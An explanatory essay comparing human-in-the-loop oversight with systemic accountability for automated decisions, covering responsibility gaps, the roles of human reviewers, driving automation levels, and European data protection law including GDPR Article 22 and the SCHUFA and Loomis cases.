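# Human-in-the-loop oversight and systemic accountability for automated decisions

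## Automated decisions and what it means to be accountable for them

Computer systems now refuse loans and steer cars, sometimes on their own and sometimes with a person checking. There are two broad approaches to deciding who must answer, to whom, and for what when one of these decisions harms someone. Human-in-the-loop oversight involves a person in the decision and holds that person, or the organisation that put them there, to account. Systemic accountability covers all the people and organisations that design, deploy, operate and regulate the system.

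Both start from the premise that a machine cannot be held responsible for its decisions. On a slide from a 1979 presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), IBM stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that it must therefore never make a management decision. Businesses dropped that conclusion long ago, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), most philosophers still agree that current computers are not moral agents in any sense that would make them responsible for what they do.

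### Two automated decisions

An automated decision is a choice affecting someone that a computer system makes, or largely shapes, by applying programmed rules or a trained model to data. Take a bank that scores loan applications by computer. The score comes out in seconds, but nothing much hangs on those seconds. A loan officer can look at the file before the refusal goes out, the applicant can complain afterwards, and the bank can still change its mind and lend the money. (Not always without loss: the house the applicant wanted may have gone to someone else.)

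A rule that a person must approve each decision can work for the bank, but not for automatic emergency braking, which detects an obstacle, estimates that a collision is close, and applies the brakes in less time than most drivers need to react. Nor can anyone undo the decision if the car stopped for a shadow and the van behind ran into it. An investigator can study the data later, but the human judgment that mattered came months or years earlier, when engineers chose how sure the system had to be before it braked. Lowering that threshold prevents more collisions with obstacles but makes the car brake needlessly more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that designers settle in advance how a system will decide, and rarely see how it affects people.

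### What accountability is, and what it is not

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution, from openness to low costs. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a concept narrow enough for an observer to establish whether an official or organisation is accountable, so he defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its account, and the actor may face consequences. If a bank refuses a loan, the bank is the actor and a financial ombudsman might be the forum. The ombudsman asks why, the bank has to give reasons, and the ombudsman can find against the bank if those reasons are poor.

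Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that without them the actor is only providing information. Consequences only need to be possible, so investigators who question a company and then clear it have still held it to account. They can also be informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often good at getting redress.

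On this definition, accountability differs from both transparency and control. A bank could publish the code of its scoring model without having to answer to any particular forum. Control is broader than accountability because it also covers orders, incentives and other ways of directing conduct beforehand, none of which obliges anyone to explain themselves. In a human-in-the-loop system, an organisation can easily give a person some control over a machine through a stop button without requiring anybody to give an account after an accident, or require the account without providing the control.

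Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but his scheme also fits companies fairly well. After a fatal crash, a carmaker may face several forums, including a criminal court, a safety regulator and the press. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum asks for its own kind of information and judges by its own criteria, so their verdicts may differ.

Accountability should also be distinguished from causation, moral responsibility, criminal guilt and civil liability, which people often conflate. A crash in May 2016 shows how these can differ. A Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Nyholm (2017) recounts in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that Tesla stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but also promised to make the sensors better at detecting moving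 objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm thinks Tesla was, in a way, admitting that its product may have helped to cause the death while denying legal and perhaps moral responsibility. Google, by contrast, had conceded that it bore "some responsibility" when one of its test cars ran into a bus three months earlier.

Anything that contributed to an event, including a sensor, can be a cause of it. Moral responsibility requires more than causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most analyses hold a person responsible only if they had some influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. Criminal guilt is a court's finding that someone committed an offence, usually with some fault such as intent or negligence, and it exposes that person to punishment. Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate, which the law can place on a manufacturer or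 a vehicle owner who did nothing blameworthy.

None of these is the same as having to answer to a forum. An insurer can pay a victim's family without anyone explaining what happened, and a carmaker can give investigators a full account and still owe nothing. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned against confusing liability with accountability, because the search for liability can end once it has found one party to pay, leaving everyone else without having to answer.

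### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when they take part in an individual decision before it takes effect, like a loan officer who must confirm each refusal. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in if something seems wrong. People are out of the loop when nobody has the chance to approve or stop the system's action, as with automatic emergency braking. Writers often use "human in the loop" to include people who only watch, and the oversight model relies on both roles. The distinction still matters because a refusal doesn't go out until the loan officer confirms it, while a monitored system continues unless someone intervenes.

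Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's position in a decision process without indicating how effective their oversight can be. For example, an officer who approves hundreds of refusals an hour with little scrutiny is still in the loop.

The usual vocabulary for road vehicles is the six levels in engineering standards body SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver must supervise continually. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but the human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the system can keep risk down within its conditions without a human having to drive, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever humans can. The levels don't cover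 emergency braking because it intervenes only momentarily and doesn't change the driver's role.

The most important distinction for accountability is between Level 2 and Level 3. The two can look identical to a passenger, since in both the car steers and brakes while the person behind the wheel does very little. At Level 2, that person is still the driver and must stay on the loop, supervising the car at every moment. At Level 3, the system drives, and the person is a backup who takes over when the system issues a takeover request. Someone who stops watching the road is therefore failing at their job at Level 2, but may be using the car exactly as its maker intended at Level 3.

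The level applies to whichever feature is running, not to the vehicle, so one car can cross this line during a journey. By "role" SAE means what the design expects of someone, whatever they actually do. A driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This is harmless as a description, and SAE is explicit that the document is not a safety standard. It causes trouble when someone infers, from the design giving the driver a task, that the driver could have done it.

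Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite research in which drivers of automated vehicles took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 55 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 in 26. Calvert and colleagues describe the driver's responsibility in such cases as nominal, because the manufacturer and the law expect the driver to exert control even though the driver may be unable to.

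### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is about machines that nobody controls well enough to deserve blame for what they do. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. This principle works well for ordinary machines. The operating manual specifies what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. If the device departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

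Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Because the system learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the algorithm will approach the shortest overall waiting time in the long run, but neither it nor the building's operator could have foreseen this particular wait. Matthias calls cases like this a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face the gap.

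Matthias argues in a footnote that having a person check each result would defeat the purpose of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. An expert could verify every diagnosis and answer for it, but the system is meant for remote areas that have no expert, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This argument works for a remote clinic but is weaker for a bank, which has loan officers and uses the computer to save their time. Matthias also argues more broadly that supervision fails when a machine has more information than its operator or works too fast for anyone to follow. This applies to emergency braking as well as to his own example, the control computer of a nuclear power plant.

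The argument has other weaknesses. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, though a manufacturer can be legally liable whether or not it had control. Unpredictability alone also does not excuse anyone. Nyholm points out that a person who knowingly uses a dangerous device driven by a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, because they chose to use something they could not predict. Nyholm argues that automated cars and weapons act in collaboration with the humans who start, supervise and manage them, which leaves much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists suppose.

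This dispute arises partly because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and argue that Matthias had described only the culpability gap. Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control. The gap can open when an automated vehicle has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Learning software can contribute to this, but so can the number of parties involved, including the driver, the carmaker, software suppliers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before computers did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on a legitimate excuse will take less care, and that victims will find it harder to get compensation.

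The gap in moral accountability concerns the everyday duty to give other people one's reasons. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, either because the model is opaque or because its maker keeps its workings secret. This notion of accountability is looser than Bovens's because it doesn't require a forum or the threat of a penalty.

Bovens's own definition applies again to the gap in public accountability, which affects officials and public agencies. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the caseworker who met the citizen to programmers and data analysts, often at a private contractor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American welfare systems whose contractors could not or would not disclose the reasons for errors in allocating benefits.

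Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. The gap appears when people do not see that duty or lack the skill or motivation to meet it. The paper's examples include a technology manager who believes that a product's effects on privacy are someone else's responsibility, and a soldier who knows the law of war but has too little training on a new weapon to follow it.

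The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation scheme would pay the crash victim but give the patient no explanation. An explainable diagnostic system would do nothing about the manager.

Several of these gaps stem from the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. A standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a mixture of software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

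### The two models side by side

Suppose a car at Level 2 kills a pedestrian while its driver is looking at a phone. Under the human-in-the-loop model, the inquiry begins with the driver, who was supposed to watch the road and could have braked. Doing so might have saved the pedestrian. A great strength of this model is that the person who will have to answer is identified in advance and knows, or ought to know, that they have this responsibility.

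Under the systemic model, the driver's lapse is only one of the facts investigators consider. They also ask why the car let the driver look away for so long, what the manufacturer had promised about the system, and who approved it for public roads. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) takes a similar view of vehicles at Level 4 and above. It argues that separate rules for drivers and vehicles no longer fit when software does the driving, and that regulators should consider the whole life of the system, from its training data to its effects on society. Matthias has also come to look beyond the individual machine, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

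Much of the disagreement between the models depends on the factual question of whether people can supervise automated systems well enough to justify holding them accountable. If they often cannot, it matters who actually gets blamed after an accident, and whether that is the person who had the least power to prevent it. Under the systemic model, the designer, the operator and the regulator each hold a share of responsibility, which makes it unclear whether any one of them still has to answer to a forum.

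## The case for a human in the loop

Defenders of human oversight argue that it establishes in advance who will have to answer for a decision. They also argue that a person can catch the machine's mistakes, notice what its rules left out, give reasons to the people affected and treat them with respect.

The plainest argument for a human in the loop is that human review can prevent mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud. It flagged claimants, sent them automatic questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody checked, and charged them with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No human took part at any stage. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human had reviewed the case. Even 44% is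 a dreadful error rate, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but review seems to have spared many people a false accusation. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

A person can also help when the software is working as it should. A program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is available if needed, which is sensible for nearly everyone. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate.

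Reasons matter because without them the person affected cannot tell whether to accept a decision or how to fight it, and some models are too complex for even their designers to explain. A human who gives reasons may also make a decision seem more legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which perceived legitimacy fell as AI's part in a legal decision grew. (Whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision mattered far more.)

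The argument from respect is that using a computer to decide something important about a person reduces them to their data. In its strong form, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. This is hard to believe when the official approves everything without checking it. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a weaker form may be easier to accept, in which the human shows respect by doing something useful, such as hearing the applicant's side.

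### Judging each case on its merits

Most of these benefits would shrink if the machines improved, but Reuben Binns's argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) would hold even if the machine were very accurate. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes this idea as treating people as unique individuals.

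A trained credit model gives the same score to any two applicants with the same recorded income, debts and payment history, whatever else is true of them. More data makes the groups of similar applicants smaller, but the score is still a generalisation from past borrowers. A loan officer can ask why an applicant missed three payments last spring and conclude that the case is unlike others with similar records.

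Loan officers generalise too, and one with twenty years' experience probably relies on generalisation almost entirely. The argument requires only that a person can set the generalisation aside, so it supports human judgment only where people actually do so.

Other writers apply the same idea to criminal justice. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, objects to tools such as COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, because they infringe a right to be treated as an individual. Making the scores fairer or more accurate would not meet that objection. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts the law's careful evaluation of a particular person with algorithms, whose authority comes from patterns in a population.

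Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination, and asks how a system with humans in the loop can accommodate all three. An officer who makes an exception for one applicant may do that applicant justice but treat the next one inconsistently. Binns also warns that organisations may apply human judgment unevenly, so that only some people get individual justice.

*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes a project at an English local authority in which software reads social care case notes and predicts which older people are likely to have a risk of falling recorded in their notes within nine months. Call-centre staff then phone those who score above a threshold and choose a service for them, such as exercise classes. The project team considered having a practitioner check the notes of everyone on the list, or only filtering out people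 who had died or lived in care homes. Either way, a person would review only the cases the software had flagged, so someone at risk whom it had missed would not get a phone call.

### Nine roles for the human

Laws and companies often put a person in the loop without deciding what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues find nine possible roles, and one person may fill several of them. Most of these roles do not require the person to improve the decision.

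| Role | Example | Must the human improve the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | A reviewer checks facial recognition matches, which are less accurate for Black women than for white men | Yes |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive | Yes, when the system fails |
| Justificatory | A judge explains the length of a sentence to the defendant | No, but the human must understand it |
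| Dignitary | A human judge passes sentence even though software predicts reoffending better | No |
| Accountability | A doctor consults diagnostic software but makes the final decision | No, but fair blame requires real power over it |
| Stand-in | An official signs off automated decisions so that the agency can show it has done something | No |
| Friction | A trader has to approve each trade in a high-speed trading system | No, being slow is enough |
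| "Warm body" | A trucker keeps a job in a truck that drives itself | No |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into software and explains the result | No |

A person who can change a decision won't necessarily improve it. Someone who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but could do the job without being able to alter them. What a person needs to be held accountable depends on whether the blame is supposed to be fair. An organisation that only wants somebody to absorb the blame can use a person with no power, but Crootof and colleagues think a human might legitimately bear responsibility if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

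A plan in Nevada shows how little a human can contribute to justifying a decision. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state intended to have AI analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would get reasons signed by a human, but five minutes is not long to consider an AI's analysis of a hearing, and the prospect of an investigation would give the referee a motive to agree.

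People also disguise one role as another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an incentive to say they are needed to catch errors, and sometimes they are right. But if errors are the concern, better software might reduce them more cheaply. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an automated truck with an alert human at the wheel. That human might be there to correct the software, to preserve a job or to take the blame, and everyone, especially the human, would benefit from knowing which.

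### The human as an oracle

How much power a person has over a decision depends partly on how the software consults them. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make this exact using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems algorithms can solve. An oracle machine is an algorithm that can pause, pass a question to an outside source called the oracle, and carry on with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the software as the algorithm, *T*, and the human as the oracle, a function *f* that gives an answer *f(w)* to each question *w*. The complete system is *T* with *f* plugged in.

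The "oracle" here is a human whose answers the designer doesn't control, so the designer has to build the software around whatever comes back. Despite the name, this person can be tired, mistaken or inconsistent.

Some questions make no difference, so the analysis counts only real queries. A query is real if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Suppose a machine is trying to guess a whole number that is the sum of two unknown whole numbers. Asking whether one of them is even rules nothing out, because the other could still make the total anything. Asking next whether the other is even is a real query, since the two answers together settle whether the total is odd or even. Whether a question is real therefore depends on the whole process. (The human may also be able to stop the machine, but the analysis doesn't count stopping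 as one of the outputs.)

This gives three ways of involving a human, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner.

Trivial monitoring involves no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner produces one route, and the driver takes or ignores it. The human can stop the process but cannot otherwise influence the result, which the software's input fully determines.

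In endpoint action, the machine asks the human exactly one real question, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. A route planner, for example, offers several routes, perhaps labelled "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction because the machine turns the whole problem into a single question for the oracle, here the human.

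Involved interaction has more than one real query, and potentially no fixed limit on the number. Suppose the driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when, computes a little, then asks what the driver needs to bring and whether anyone else is coming, with each answer affecting the next question. It may end by suggesting the train, or another day closer to the sibling's birthday. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can consult the oracle repeatedly.

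Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because it lets a given human help solve the widest range of problems. But the number of questions a system asks can be a misleading measure of human involvement. A planner that always asks the same twenty yes-or-no questions could in principle replace them with one menu of 2<sup>20</sup> routes, about a million, so mathematically it is close to endpoint action. Yet a driver could answer twenty questions, however tedious, but could not use that menu. A company could also ask questions and ignore the answers. And a human with a real choice may stop exercising it. If a bank lends to everyone above a certain credit score and refuses everyone below it, its loan officer is back to trivial monitoring.

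### Easier to explain, harder to attribute

Chiodo and colleagues argue that making a decision easier to understand conflicts with making it easier to hold someone responsible for it, although people often expect human involvement to do both. Each real query reveals part of the computation, because the software has to express something about its current state in terms a person can follow. A route planner that queries its user leaves a record of questions and answers, while one that only recommends a single route leaves its whole computation opaque.

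But the same exchanges make responsibility harder to assign. Each answer changes what the software does next, and each question may change how the person sees the problem. If the trip goes badly, the fault could lie in one of the driver's answers, the question that prompted it, or something the software did afterwards. Responsibility is easier to assign when a driver simply accepts a route, because the driver has made a single, visible decision.

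Keeping a log and rerunning the software with one answer changed should identify the cause of a failure reasonably well if the questions are fixed in advance. In an involved interaction, however, changing the third answer leads to different later questions, and nobody knows how the driver would have answered those. Chiodo and colleagues are right that even complete logs may not reveal what caused a failure. They call the trade-off between explainability and responsibility "unavoidable", which seems too strong. Their formalism defines neither term, so this part of the argument is informal, and how severe the trade-off is probably varies a good deal between systems.

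It is not always fair to blame the person who is easiest to identify. Someone who approves an opaque recommendation may have had almost no basis for judging it. Chiodo and colleagues think that European data protection and AI law should encourage involved interaction with the system, and that courts should then avoid scapegoating the human when responsibility is hard to assign.

One proposed model for liability comes from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly disease that a single asbestos fibre can trigger. Workers who had been exposed by several employers could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure time paid 30% of the damages. A 2006 statute later let victims claim the full amount from one employer, which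 could seek contributions from the rest. Under this approach, a company that overworked its human overseers or used badly biased training data could owe compensation even if nobody could show which failing caused the harm. Some legal scholars have criticised the asbestos decisions for resting more on public policy than on legal principle, and a court might hesitate to extend them.

### What an overseer needs

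A system can offer someone a real choice without equipping them to make it well. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work Chiodo and colleagues summarise, propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgment and the power to intervene effectively, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Sterz and colleagues regard the four conditions as jointly sufficient and each one as necessary, so oversight is ineffective if any one is unmet.

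The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows how demanding human oversight is, even with fairly simple technology. The cathedral's detection system sent the monitoring office a short message reading "fire", without the exact location. French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so a human had to check. The employee on duty was on his third day and working unsupervised. He phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, but couldn't reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

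The employee clearly lacked understanding, and Chiodo and colleagues also list insufficient power and a lack of courage among the failures. His intentions seem to have been fine. Other people controlled most of what went wrong, since they had written the alarm message, arranged the training and set the procedure. The four conditions describe an individual, but an organisation has to create most of them. Experiments can test whether it can do so reliably for people supervising automation.

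### Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) finds no successful general justification for a right to have a human decide one's case. Huq focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. Because humans design all these systems, a meaningful right would have to guarantee human judgment after the machine has classified someone.

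Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when, in the words of the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq argues that a procedure should be judged by all the errors it produces, even though it seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should have such a person. A human reviewer will correct some of the machine's errors and add others, so the total may go up if the machine was more accurate than the reviewer.

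As evidence, Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. Another example is the sentencing guidelines that American federal judges had to follow until 2005, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq acknowledges that disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement is flawed. Binns might see some of the variation as individual justice, though hardly the racial disparities.

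Huq also doubts that restricting appeals to people whom the machine turns down would work. Along with people like Catherine Taylor, the reviewer would hear from "Elizabeth Taylors", whose claims the machine rightly refused but who have the money or education to argue well, and could not easily tell them apart. Mistakes in their favour also do harm, for example by giving them a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, new reasons may be irrelevant. And if the machine is missing important information, correcting one case leaves the fault in place for everybody else. Huq would instead give people a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with audits and testing of the whole system.

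This is a strong argument against relying on humans to correct errors, at least where the machine works well. It is less help to someone facing a machine like MIDAS. Huq would presumably say that Michigan owed its claimants a better system. I agree, but they needed their wages back in the meantime. An agency can also learn from individual complaints that its system is broken, and Huq accepts that individual review may have some use as a diagnostic tool.

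The argument is weaker against the roles that don't depend on accuracy. Huq points out that a hurried official may humiliate or dislike an applicant, so a decision by an impersonal machine could do less harm to the applicant's dignity. This is plausible for some people and offices, but Huq offers it as a possibility, not a finding. Huq also admits to having no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part as equals.

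Huq argues that nobody can have a right to mercy, because it is discretionary by nature. Tasioulas (2024), by contrast, says in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that his earlier articles defended a strong role for mercy and equity in judging. Even if Huq is right, a defendant might still have a right to face someone capable of showing mercy.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the idea that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and may never handle. Automation also favours what is easy to quantify, which can change the nature of the decision. If so, comparing error rates misses part of the loss, because the human and the machine are not making quite the same decision. But they also say that humans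 often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument supports leaving some decisions entirely to people more strongly than it supports adding a reviewer at the end.

Other replies accept Huq's case for fixing whole systems but deny that this is enough. Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues that audits and oversight boards are suited to reducing error and bias, but that concerns about dignity and justification call for individual rights as well. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose a right to challenge a decision, modelled on due process, alongside systemic regulation. This would let Catherine Taylor demand an answer without requiring a human to approve every case beforehand. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing European right has failed to ensure accurate decisions or to protect dignity. Adams-Prassl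 argues that the law should instead foster the agency of the people affected, which it can't do through humans in the loop alone.

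## How data protection and AI law rely on human oversight

The European right to a human decision, which Adams-Prassl criticises, is the best known of many related rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that give people some role when public bodies use algorithms, and sorted them by the principle each emphasised.

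Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, so they apply only where no person took part. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, meaning that a person must be free to depart from a computer's advice. The other seven require "meaningful" human input, since a person can take part in a decision without affecting it.

These numbers are a better guide to what kinds of rule exist than to how common each kind is. Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic articles and news stories, and ten of the fourteen that stress discretion concern American risk-assessment tools that Green included because they were controversial. Green doubts that any of the three approaches works, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify a tool publicly before adopting it.

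### A judge's discretion

The clearest example of a court relying on discretion is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the developer kept its method secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate, and because his sentence should have been based on his own case rather than on how groups of people behave.

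The court upheld the sentence. It accepted that COMPAS predicts from group data, but reasoned that a judge who also knows the facts of the case can give the score whatever weight it deserves, or none. Green quotes its view that courts should "exercise discretion when assessing a COMPAS risk score". But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required any report that includes a score to carry written warnings about the score's weaknesses.

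This reasoning relies on the judge's discretion to justify using a tool that nobody in the courtroom could examine. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. A judge who can't tell why a score is high is free to ignore it but has little basis for deciding when to. Still, a judge explains the sentence in public, and a higher court can overturn it, so judges face more accountability than most people who review algorithmic output.

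Officials have used the same argument outside the courts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to predict which children reported to its child welfare service will later be removed from their homes. When critics worried that the model would end up determining which families to investigate, the county replied that supervisors had "full discretion" over that choice.

### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

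Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing can include profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting whether they will repay a loan.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are made without human involvement and have a serious effect. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. If a bank's software refuses a loan and sends the letter without anyone looking at the file, Article 22 applies. It doesn't apply to a trivial decision, such as which advertisement the bank shows on its website, or, on the face of it, to a refusal that a loan officer has approved.

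A bank can still automate a serious decision, but only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, the bank needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must also provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human at the bank intervene, to express one's point of view, and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

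Article 22 doesn't apply if a human takes part before the decision is made. When it applies, its safeguards bring in a human afterwards, but only if the applicant asks. Green objects that this leaves people to seek help after the harm is done, and that many won't know they can.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. Suppose the bank pays someone to click "confirm" on every refusal its software recommends. Under a literal reading of the rule, the decisions are no longer solely automated, so the bank needs no exception, and applicants lose their right to human intervention because the person clicking "confirm" counts as having intervened. Green points out that a rule like this can encourage organisations to add a superficial reviewer, and that it has no effect on many of the most controversial public systems because a person already makes the final decision.

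In 2018 the joint working party of European data protection authorities tried to close the loophole with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Courts can also examine whether a human reviewer had a meaningful role in a decision. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, and had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome. Placing the burden of proof on Uber mattered because drivers have no way of knowing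 what a reviewer looked at.

### When the score is the decision

A different problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

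The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

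The judges worried that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of the automated part, while the bank, which did owe one, would usually not know how the score was produced. They therefore read "decision" broadly enough to cover SCHUFA, which did know. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person concerned has invoked it.

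The judgment goes well beyond asking who made the final decision. Even when a loan officer at the bank signs every letter, the credit agency has made an automated decision if the officer nearly always follows the score. The Court set no threshold for how "strongly" the bank must rely on the score. The judgment presumably covers a bank that refuses 99 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, but it is much less clear whether it covers one whose officers talk to such applicants and lend to a third of them.

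The Court considered how automated decisions should be explained in a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her finances inadequate. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the parties disagreed about what that meant.

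The Court held that the company doing the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that she can understand. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step of the computation would not be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with a higher income. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

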